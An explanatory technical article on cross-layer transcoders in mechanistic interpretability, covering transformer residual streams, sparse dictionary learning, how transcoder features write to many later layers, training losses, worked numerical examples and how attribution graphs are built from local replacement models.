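# Cross-layer transcoders: sparse features that write to many later layers

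## Background: transcoders and replacement models

A cross-layer transcoder is a tool from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. It replaces one kind of component in a language model, the MLP layer, with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers call these units features and hope that each one stands for a single recognisable concept, so that a person can follow a computation from feature to feature. In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used cross-layer transcoders to draw diagrams of how a model gets from a prompt to its next word.

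A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of many layers, whereas in earlier tools of this type it contributed to the output of only one. The reasons for this design lie in the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. In each layer an attention block, followed by an MLP block, computes something from the vector at a token position and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Because the blocks only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus every block's output so far. Write $r^{\ell}$ for the stream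 that enters layer $\ell$ at one position, $x^{\ell}$ for the stream after attention has added its part, and $y^{\ell}$ for the output of the MLP. Then

$$x^{\ell} = r^{\ell} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{\ell,h}, \qquad y^{\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad r^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}$$

where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which operate in parallel. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. (Most models also rescale the vector before each block. This step, normalization, is missing from the equations.)

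A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Both operations are linear. Whatever an early layer writes remains a separate term in the sum many layers later, unless another layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a distant one therefore gives "virtual weights" that connect the two directly.

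Attention moves information between positions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued it with "Austin". The model's prediction comes from the stream at the last token, "is", so anything it uses about Dallas has to arrive there through attention. A head does this in two separable steps. For the current position $t$ it computes a weight $A_{t,s}$ for each position $s$ up to and including $t$, by comparing a query vector at $t$ with a key vector at $s$. It then multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

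$$\text{attn}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, r_s$$

The attention weights, or attention pattern, determine which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. If the pattern for a given prompt is held fixed, the rest of the head is linear. Anthropic's circuit tracing fixes the pattern in this way, so its diagrams show what information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but don't explain why the attention weights had the values they did.

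The MLP acts on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron. With attention patterns and normalization held fixed, the MLPs are the only nonlinear part of the network left, and they are where interpretability researchers long had the least success. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 analysis for that reason.

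### Why neurons mix concepts, and how a sparse dictionary separates them

A typical neuron in an MLP is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, so trying to understand the MLP one neuron at a time mostly fails.

The usual explanation is superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If a network assigns concepts to such directions, and only a few concepts are present at once, they interfere little with each other. The network can then represent many more concepts than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many of them. The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer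 model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for each concept to have its own. With or without superposition, if concepts correspond to directions rather than neurons, researchers need a method for finding those directions.

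Sparse dictionary learning is such a method. It is older than language models: neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s to decompose natural images. Given many activation vectors $h$, one looks for a matrix $D$ (the dictionary), with many more columns than $h$ has dimensions, such that

$$h \approx D z$$

with almost all entries of $z$ equal to zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $z$ lists how strongly each direction is present. The older algorithms solve for a new $z$ for every $h$, which is too slow for a language model's billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets around this by training an encoder, a single matrix followed by a nonlinearity, to predict $z$ from $h$ in one step. Its training loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the entries of $z$.

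Many directions that SAEs find are easy to label from the texts on which they are active. But the decomposition need not be unique. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat a set of SAE features as one valid approximation among several, and the same caution applies to transcoders, which grew out of SAEs.

### The per-layer transcoder

An SAE takes an activation apart and puts the same activation back together. A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations. The encoder computes the feature activations from the MLP's input,

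$$a^{\ell} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{enc}^{\ell}\right)$$

and the decoder turns them into an estimate of the MLP's output,

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + b_{dec}^{\ell}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines how active the feature is on a given input. It also has a decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, which is scaled by that activation and added to the output. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true $y^{\ell}$, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The transcoder is itself an MLP, but much wider than the original.

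The change of target determines whether a researcher can trace a computation through the MLP. With one SAE on the input side of an MLP and another on the output side, an input feature affects an output feature through the original neurons. Each SAE feature is a combination of many neurons, and how any neuron responds to a small change in its input depends on the rest of the prompt, which determines whether the neuron is above or below its threshold. The derivative that links the two features therefore changes from prompt to prompt.

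In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate some feature after the MLP. It would not show whether English surnames also activate that later feature, or whether the later feature stays at zero in some sentences where the Polish feature is active.

With transcoders the original neurons drop out of the calculation. An active feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ adds $a_i\, d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder vector. The stream carries that term unchanged to a later layer, where feature $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is therefore

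$$a_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so only the activation $a_i$ changes with the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5 and the Polish-surname feature has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the input of the later feature; at an activation of 1, it adds 0.5. When the two features are at different token positions, the decoder vector is first multiplied by an attention head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and by the attention weight. The effect is still linear as long as the attention pattern is fixed.

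This linearity holds only for the input to feature $j$ before its ReLU, so a contribution has no effect on the feature's activation if the total input stays below the threshold. It also covers only direct effects. Feature $i$ may also affect $j$ through features in the layers between them, and these indirect effects appear as paths of several steps. Finally, the dot products describe the transcoder, so they apply to the real MLP only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it.

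The same method works on the token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the researchers could guess, without looking at any sentences, that the feature responds to mostly Polish surnames.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared transcoders with SAEs on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found the transcoders about as sparse and accurate, or better. The researchers also interpreted 50 random features of each kind from one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which kind each feature was. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. This difference is too small to favor either kind with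 samples of 50, so the ability to trace circuits came with no visible loss of interpretability.

A replacement model is the original network with every MLP's output replaced by the output of a transcoder trained for that layer, while the attention layers stay the same. Its errors compound because each layer receives input that earlier layers have already distorted. To correct these errors when studying a single prompt, researchers add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction at each layer, and fix attention and normalization at their original values. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but it is not guaranteed to compute that output in the same way.

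### From one layer to many

Transcoders trained separately for each layer often learn the same concept once per layer, which fills a diagram of the computation with copies. This happens because a concept that enters the residual stream early tends to stay there, and later MLPs may write it again, more strongly. Two neighbouring layers may also compute a concept jointly, each supplying part of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which two concepts persist over five layers and combine along the way into a third, which also persists. Per-layer dictionaries need 13 features to describe this, with arrows that mostly show a concept at one layer causing itself at the next. A dictionary shared by all the layers would need three features.

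For their post, an Anthropic research note from October 2024, they also trained one crosscoder, a dictionary that reads from and writes to all layers at once, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, which means that the layers share a good deal of structure. At large budgets, however, it needed about twice the computing power to reach the same loss. A later paper, *fmxcoders*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also holds that many features span several layers but reports that ordinary crosscoders mostly miss them, with only one or two layers on average effectively driving each feature's activation. That result concerns dictionaries that read from many layers, whereas each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one.

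The cross-layer transcoder first appears in the same October note, in a few lines on preliminary experiments. It combines the transcoder with the crosscoder's dictionary, which is shared across layers. Dunefsky and colleagues had published their transcoder circuits in June 2024, crediting earlier proposals by Templeton and colleagues and by Li and colleagues for the basic concept. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues noted that this could make circuits far shallower than the model itself, but warned that its causal account "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

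The full method followed on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described and tested the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied it to a series of case studies. Almost everything known about cross-layer transcoders in their original form comes from the two models studied in these papers.

The smaller one, 18L, is a research model with 18 layers. Its first layer has no MLP, so its transcoders have only 17 layers. Anthropic only pretrained 18L, so it continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Ameisen and colleagues built transcoders for it with between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. When they ran the largest as a replacement model, its most likely next token matched 18L's on half of their test prompts. They chose prompts that 18L completes correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence,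 so the easiest cases do not inflate the figure.

The other model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, which was Anthropic's lightweight production model when the papers came out. Its largest transcoder has 30 million features, and Ameisen and colleagues trained it on about 16 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for the largest one on 18L. In this model's diagram for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The diagram also shows a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features in their place, the output changed to "Sacramento". The researchers selected clean cases like this one, and they estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they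 tried.

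## How a cross-layer transcoder computes its outputs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one encoder for each layer of the model it imitates, and its features have a separate decoder for every layer they can write to. In a three-layer model, the features of layer 1 have three decoders, those of layer 2 have two and those of layer 3 have one. The equations below describe a single token position because the features, like the MLPs they replace, act on each position separately.

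### From the residual stream to the reconstruction

The encoder at layer $\ell$ reads $x^{\ell}$, the same vector that the original MLP receives. Ameisen and colleagues define the feature activations as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the stream is that feature's input $z$. JumpReLU compares $z$ with a threshold $\theta$, which the feature acquires in training:

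$$\text{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a JumpReLU sets an input of 0.3 to 0 and leaves an input of 2 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU would leave both unchanged. Other activation functions can replace the JumpReLU. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that keeps a fixed number of features with the highest scores.

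The decoders then estimate the MLP's output. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), this estimate uses only the features of the same layer. In a CLT it adds up contributions from the features of all layers up to and including $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors through which the features of layer $\ell'$ write to the MLP output of layer $\ell$. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, also adds a constant bias term to each encoder and to each layer's reconstruction, whereas Ameisen and colleagues use neither.

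A single feature has one encoder vector, one activation and a decoder vector for each layer from its own to the last. The activation scales all the decoder vectors, so doubling it doubles the feature's contribution to each of those layers. The decoder vectors can differ in length and direction from layer to layer. There is some reason to allow this, since Lindsey and colleagues found that in a crosscoder they had trained on an 18-layer model, the decoder directions of most features drifted substantially across layers, though much less than chance would produce.

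The transcoder computes a feature's activation once, at the layer the feature reads from, but the feature's contributions enter the residual stream one layer at a time. A layer-1 feature's contribution to layer 3 enters only when the forward pass reaches the layer-3 MLP. Features at layers 2 and 3 read the stream before then, so they cannot read that contribution.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with three layers and a two-dimensional residual stream, and leaves out attention and normalization. The CLT has two features, each with a threshold of 0.5.

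The stream at layer 1 is $(2,1)$. Feature $f$ reads from it with the encoder vector $(1,0)$, so its input is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 = 2$. This is above the threshold, so the activation is 2. Per unit of activation, $f$ writes $(1,0)$ to layer 1, $(0.5,0)$ to layer 2 and $(0,1)$ to layer 3.

The reconstruction of the first MLP's output is therefore $2 \cdot (1,0) = (2,0)$. Added to the stream, it gives $(4,1)$ at layer 2. Feature $g$ reads this with the encoder vector $(0,1)$ and gets an activation of 1. Per unit, it writes $(0,1)$ to layer 2 and $(1,0)$ to layer 3. The contributions add up as follows:

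| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $f$ (activation 2) | $(2,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,2)$ |
| From $g$ (activation 1) | none | $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Reconstructed MLP output | $(2,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,2)$ |

The stream grows from $(4,1)$ to $(5,2)$ after the second MLP and to $(6,4)$ after the third. No feature in this example reads at layer 3, so the reconstruction of the third MLP comes entirely from features at earlier layers. The first coordinate of the second MLP's output also comes from $f$ alone, which reads only the layer-1 stream. If attention brought in new information at layer 2, $f$ would still add $(1,0)$ there and $(0,2)$ at layer 3. Only features that read at layer 2 or later could respond to the new information.

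### The loss, and why all layers train together

Training adjusts the transcoder's weights and thresholds. The language model itself stays frozen, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes in its account of the method. For each token, the reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the reconstructed and the true MLP output, summed over layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

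A sparsity penalty, or an activation rule such as TopK, keeps most activations at zero.

Suppose the true MLP outputs in the example are $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The first two reconstructions are exact, and the third, $(1,2)$, is off by 1 in its first coordinate. The loss is $0 + 0 + 1 = 1$.

A plain sum like this gives the most weight to layers with large outputs. In many transformers the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, as Ameisen and colleagues observed in 18L, so late layers could dominate the loss. Zhuo and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each layer's MLP inputs and outputs beforehand, which gives vectors at every layer about the same length and makes their errors comparable. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on 18L had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, averaged over layers. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7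 percent.

With PLTs, the loss splits into a separate problem for each layer, so a researcher can train the layer-12 transcoder without training the others. A CLT's loss doesn't split this way because features from different layers contribute to the same reconstruction. In the example, $f$ supplies $(0,2)$ of the true layer-3 output $(2,2)$, so the best layer-3 decoder vector for $g$ is the remainder, $(2,0)$. If $f$ wrote nothing to layer 3, the best vector for $g$ would be $(2,2)$. The best decoder vectors for one feature therefore depend on what the other features write, including features that read at other layers.

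Training the layers in order, freezing each layer's features before training the next, would also work less well. The layer-1 features would learn to predict as much of the later outputs as they could, including parts that features closer to those outputs would predict better.

The shared activation ties the layers together as well. For a feature $i$ that reads at layer $\ell$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is

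$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{rec}}{\partial a_i} = 2 \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} \left(\hat{y}^{k} - y^{k}\right) \cdot d_i^{\,\ell \to k}$$

where $d_i^{\,\ell \to k}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $k$. Errors at all the layers to which the feature writes therefore affect how training changes its encoder. For $g$, the layer-2 term is zero, because the reconstruction there is exact. The layer-3 term is $2 \cdot (-1,0) \cdot (1,0) = -2$, so a higher activation would reduce the loss. But a higher activation also increases what $g$ writes to layer 2, where no change is needed. The best compromise on this input is an activation of 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 at each of the two layers and a total loss of 0.5. Lengthening the layer-3 decoder vector to $(2,0)$ removes the error completely, since this vector affects no other layer.

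One input is not enough to settle such questions in real training. On this token, the loss would be the same if $g$ rather than $f$ supplied the $(0,2)$ at layer 3. The two arrangements differ only on tokens where one of the features is active without the other, or where their activations are in a different ratio. Training therefore needs the activations of all layers for many tokens. Ameisen and colleagues store these activations and shuffle them token by token before training, and report that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results.

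### Training on the original model's activations

During training, every encoder reads the residual stream of the original model. The reconstructions only enter the loss, so an error at layer 1 doesn't affect the input to the layer-2 encoder. All the encoders can therefore run in parallel.

When the CLT runs as a replacement model, its reconstructions become part of the stream. Changing $f$'s decoder vector for layer 1 from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.25)$ changes the layer-1 reconstruction from the correct $(2,0)$ to $(2,0.5)$. In training, $g$ still reads the true layer-2 stream, $(4,1)$, so its activation stays at 1. In the replacement model, the layer-2 stream becomes $(4,1.5)$, so $g$'s activation rises to 1.5. This changes the layer-2 reconstruction from $(1,1)$ to $(1,1.5)$ and the layer-3 reconstruction from $(1,2)$ to $(1.5,2)$. The error in layer 1 therefore alters the outputs of all three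 layers, although $f$'s own contributions to layers 2 and 3 are unchanged.

The training loss does not include these knock-on effects. Ameisen and colleagues describe the activations inside a running replacement model as "off-distribution" because the encoders receive inputs unlike those in training. A low reconstruction loss therefore does not guarantee that the replacement model will produce the right next token.

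Accepting this mismatch avoids training the encoder on wrong examples, because the target $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP's response to the original stream, not to a distorted one. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that a transcoder trained to match the model's activations at every layer, rather than only its final output, is more likely to copy the model's mechanism. Draye and colleagues tried directly optimising a score for how much of the model's output the features account for, but report unstable and noisy results.

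### How the design relates to per-layer transcoders and crosscoders

All the decoders of a three-layer CLT fit into one matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \hat{y}^{1} \\ \hat{y}^{2} \\ \hat{y}^{3} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{dec}^{1 \to 1} & 0 & 0 \\ W_{dec}^{1 \to 2} & W_{dec}^{2 \to 2} & 0 \\ W_{dec}^{1 \to 3} & W_{dec}^{2 \to 3} & W_{dec}^{3 \to 3} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a^{1} \\ a^{2} \\ a^{3} \end{pmatrix}$$

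The zeros above the diagonal mean that no feature writes to a layer before its own. If the blocks below the diagonal are also zero, each layer's reconstruction depends only on that layer's features, and the CLT is a set of PLTs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) therefore calls standard transcoders "a degenerate case" of CLTs.

If we set the later decoders to zero in the example, $f$ contributes only to layer 1 and $g$ only to layer 2. The reconstructions become $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Restoring the earlier values without changing $g$ requires new features. A new layer-2 feature could read $(1,0)$, with an activation of 4, and write $(0.25,0)$ per unit of activation. A new layer-3 feature could read $(1,0)$ from the stream $(5,2)$, with an activation of 5, and write $(0.2,0.4)$ per unit. Both detect the same direction as $f$, so the PLTs now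 have three features for one concept.

A CLT whose decoders to later layers are all zero is equivalent to a set of PLTs, so the best CLT reconstructs the outputs at least as accurately as the best PLTs with the same number of features per layer. Training may not find the best weights, however, and this comparison does not account for the extra memory and compute that the additional decoders require.

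A general crosscoder differs from a CLT on the input side. Lindsey and colleagues compute a crosscoder feature's activation by adding up what its encoders read at all layers:

$$a = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{enc}^{\ell}\, h^{\ell} + b_{enc}\right)$$

where $h^{\ell}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. From this one set of activations, the decoders reconstruct every layer, including the first.

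Such a crosscoder can describe a completed forward pass, but it cannot replace the MLPs during one. Suppose a feature reads $(1,0)$ at layer 1 and $(0,1)$ at layer 3. In the example, its activation would be $2 + 2 = 4$. But the second 2 comes from the layer-3 stream, which depends on the output of the layer-1 MLP, and the feature would have to help produce that output before its own activation could be computed. A CLT avoids this circular dependency because each of its features reads at one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones.

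This restriction may mean that a CLT needs more features. Lindsey and colleagues tested it on crosscoders that reconstruct the residual stream. When each feature could read only one layer and write only to that layer and later ones, the crosscoder needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match an unrestricted one. The factor could differ for CLTs, which reconstruct MLP outputs instead.

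### How far trained features use their later decoders

The architecture lets a feature write to all later layers, but training could in principle leave the later decoders close to zero. Ameisen and colleagues report that this did not generally happen in their CLTs. Some features contribute mainly to one or a few layers, others have strong outputs all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. They don't give a numerical distribution.

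Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, provide numbers for two openly available CLTs. One belongs to Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and has 16,384 features per layer. The other belongs to Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and has 32,768 features per layer. The Llama transcoder uses JumpReLU and the Gemma transcoder plain ReLU. For each feature, they calculate a cross-layer decoder ratio, the share of its squared decoder norm that belongs to layers after its own:

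$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{\sum_{k > \ell} \left\| d_i^{\,\ell \to k} \right\|^2}{\sum_{k \ge \ell} \left\| d_i^{\,\ell \to k} \right\|^2}$$

A PLT feature has a ratio of 0. In the three-layer example, the squared norms of $f$'s decoder vectors are 1, 0.25 and 1, so its ratio is $1.25 / 2.25$, or about 0.56. For $g$ it is 0.5.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the ratio at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma and layers 0, 4, 8 and 12 of Llama. They also compared each feature's encoder vector with the input directions of the MLP neurons in the same layer. Features that did not resemble any single neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. Late layers also had a distinct group of features whose encoders closely matched one neuron and whose ratios were lower, around 0.5. At every layer they examined, features that matched a neuron more closely tended to have lower ratios, with correlations between −0.59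 and −0.93.

The direction of this result makes sense, since a real neuron writes only to its own layer's output. More surprisingly, features that read the stream in nearly the same way as a neuron still have about half of their squared decoder norm in later layers.

A ratio of 0.8 means different things at different depths. A feature at layer 0 of Gemma has 26 decoder vectors. If they were equally long, the ratio would be $25/26$, or 0.96, so a feature with a ratio of 0.8 writes more strongly to its own layer than to the average later layer. A feature at layer 12 of Llama has only four decoder vectors, and equal lengths would give 0.75, so a feature there with a ratio of 0.8 writes slightly less strongly to its own layer than to the average later layer. The ratio also doesn't show how many later layers a feature writes to. A feature that writes strongly to just one of them can score as high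 as one that writes to all, so these figures are compatible with the mixed picture that Ameisen and colleagues describe.

A large norm also does not prove that a later decoder is useful. Two features that are active together can cancel each other's contributions. If the training data have not been rescaled, decoder vectors for later layers may be longer only because the MLP outputs there are larger. Ameisen and colleagues initialise all decoder weights from the same random range, whatever layer they write to, so an untrained feature already has a ratio close to the value for equal lengths. If the two open CLTs were initialised in a similar way, features that training had barely changed would also have high ratios.

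Evidence from crosscoders suggests that a feature's decoder norms may not reflect its function at each layer. *fmxcoders* found that the features of ordinary crosscoders mostly depended on only one or two layers, even though their decoder norms were spread evenly over all the layers.

Even when a feature's contribution to a later layer is real, the original model may have produced it differently. Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that norms spread over several layers may reflect later amplification rather than joint computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model's computation, because the features that use them most are the least similar to neurons. But a feature for a concept that many neurons in several layers compute together would also use these connections heavily and resemble no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call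 this part of their work preliminary and draw no firm conclusion from two small models about whether the features unlike any neuron are faithful.

Better evidence that later decoders contribute to the reconstruction comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. In one version, each layer had exactly 10 active features per token. In another, the layers shared a total of 360, and the last layer averaged only 0.90 active features of its own. Yet the share of variance left unexplained rose by at most 2.2 percentage points in any layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to features from earlier layers helping to reconstruct the outputs of the last ones. A single strong feature in the last layer might also partly explain why the increase was so small. The result shows that earlier features can predict much of what late MLPs write, but the late MLPs may still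 compute it afresh from the residual stream.

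## How outputs to many layers enter an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced its next token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues draw the graph from the local replacement model for that prompt, not from the CLT alone.

### From the trained transcoder to the local replacement model

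The local replacement model, as *Circuit Tracing* defines it, puts the CLT in place of the MLPs and reuses the attention patterns and normalization denominators from an ordinary run of the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token position, it also adds a constant vector that makes up for the CLT's error:

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

Normalization divides the stream by a measure of its size, so a feature that writes a long vector weakens everything else in the stream. Freezing the denominator makes this step linear, because it then only multiplies the stream by constants. Some models first subtract the mean of the entries, but that operation is already linear. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to an image generator, therefore recomputes the mean and freezes only the denominator.

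On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model matches the original model's activations and output exactly, apart from rounding. Layer 1 receives the same embeddings, and its attention heads use the same patterns, so they add the same vectors. The layer-1 features therefore read the same residual stream as in the original model. By the definition of $\varepsilon^1$, their reconstruction plus the error equals the original MLP output, so layer 2 also starts from the original stream. The same reasoning applies at each later layer, up to the logits. In the three-layer example, the CLT reconstructed the third MLP's output as $(1,2)$ instead of $(2,2)$. Adding the error vector $(1,0)$ corrects this, so the final stream is $(7,4)$ rather than $(6,4)$.

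This argument holds for any transcoder, however bad. If no feature were ever active, the error vectors would equal the full MLP outputs and the match would still be exact, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the computation correctly.

A CLT can have small errors and still respond differently from the original model when its activations change. Suppose the second MLP in the example sets the first coordinate of its output to a quarter of the first coordinate of its input. On this prompt the input is 4, so it writes 1. In the CLT, $f$ also writes 1, but computes it from the layer-1 stream. If the layer-2 coordinate were lowered from 4 to 2, the original MLP would write 0.5 and $f$ would still write 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away. Shabalin and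 Piotrowski hold that perturbing a good replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original, which is a harder test than reconstruction.

### The four kinds of node

The only nonlinear operation left in the local replacement model is the threshold that each feature applies to its input. The input itself is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the attribution graph displays this sum. *Circuit Tracing* defines four kinds of node:

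| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one position, that the CLT failed to reconstruct | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of one candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

A feature has one node for each token on which it is active, placed at the layer where it reads, even if it writes to fifteen layers. The largest CLT for 18L has 88 active features per token on average, so a ten-token prompt would give about 880 feature nodes, along with 170 error nodes. There are far fewer output nodes. Ameisen and colleagues add candidate tokens until these cover 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and fewer than three were enough in the cases they studied.

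Error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the CLT explains them, so a path traced backwards stops there. In one test, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with garbled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Inactive features have no nodes, so the graph leaves out cases where the important event is one feature keeping another inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about a famous athlete would normally not show the suppressed features, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers.

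### How an edge adds up several layers of writing

For a single token position, without attention or normalization, the edge weights follow directly from the structure of the residual stream. A target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ reads the stream just before that layer's MLP. At this point the stream contains the embedding and the outputs of all earlier MLPs. Each of those outputs is a sum of feature contributions and an error, so the input to $t$ is

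$$e_t \cdot x^{\ell_t} = e_t \cdot \text{emb} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell_t - 1} \left( \sum_{s:\, \ell_s \le k} a_s \, e_t \cdot d_s^{\,\ell_s \to k} + e_t \cdot \varepsilon^{k} \right)$$

where $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, $a_s$ the activation of a source feature $s$, and $d_s^{\,\ell_s \to k}$ its decoder vector for layer $k$. A source feature appears in this sum once for every layer that it writes to before $t$ reads. Collecting these terms gives the weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$:

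$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t \cdot d_s^{\,\ell_s \to k}$$

Now add a feature $t$ at layer 3 of the example, with the encoder vector $(1,0)$. The layer-3 stream is $(5,2)$, so the input to $t$ is 5. Its sources are:

| Source | Written before $t$ reads | Edge to $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(2,1)$ | 2 |
| $f$ (activation 2) | $2 \cdot (1,0)$ at layer 1 and $2 \cdot (0.5,0)$ at layer 2 | $2 \times (1 + 0.5) = 3$ |
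| $g$ (activation 1) | $(0,1)$ at layer 2 | 0 |
| Total | $(5,2)$ | 5 |

The edge from $g$ shows why the sum stops one layer before the target. Feature $g$ also writes $(1,0)$ to layer 3, the direction that $t$ reads, but this vector is part of the third MLP's output, and $t$ reads the stream before that output is added. Counting it would wrongly give $t$ an input of 6. For the same reason, two features that read at the same layer never have an edge between them.

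An output node comes after all the layers, so a feature's edge to it includes all of the feature's writes. Suppose that the logit of some token is the sum of the two coordinates of the final stream, $(7,4)$, so the logit is 11. Suppose also that $t$ writes $(0.1,0)$ to layer 3 per unit of activation. With an activation of 5, it contributes $(0.5,0)$, which halves the layer-3 error to $(0.5,0)$. The edges to the output are then 3 from the embedding, 5 from $f$, 2 from $g$, 0.5 from $t$ and 0.5 from the error node, which add up to 11. The edge from $f$ includes 2 from its write to layer 3, which $t$ could not read.

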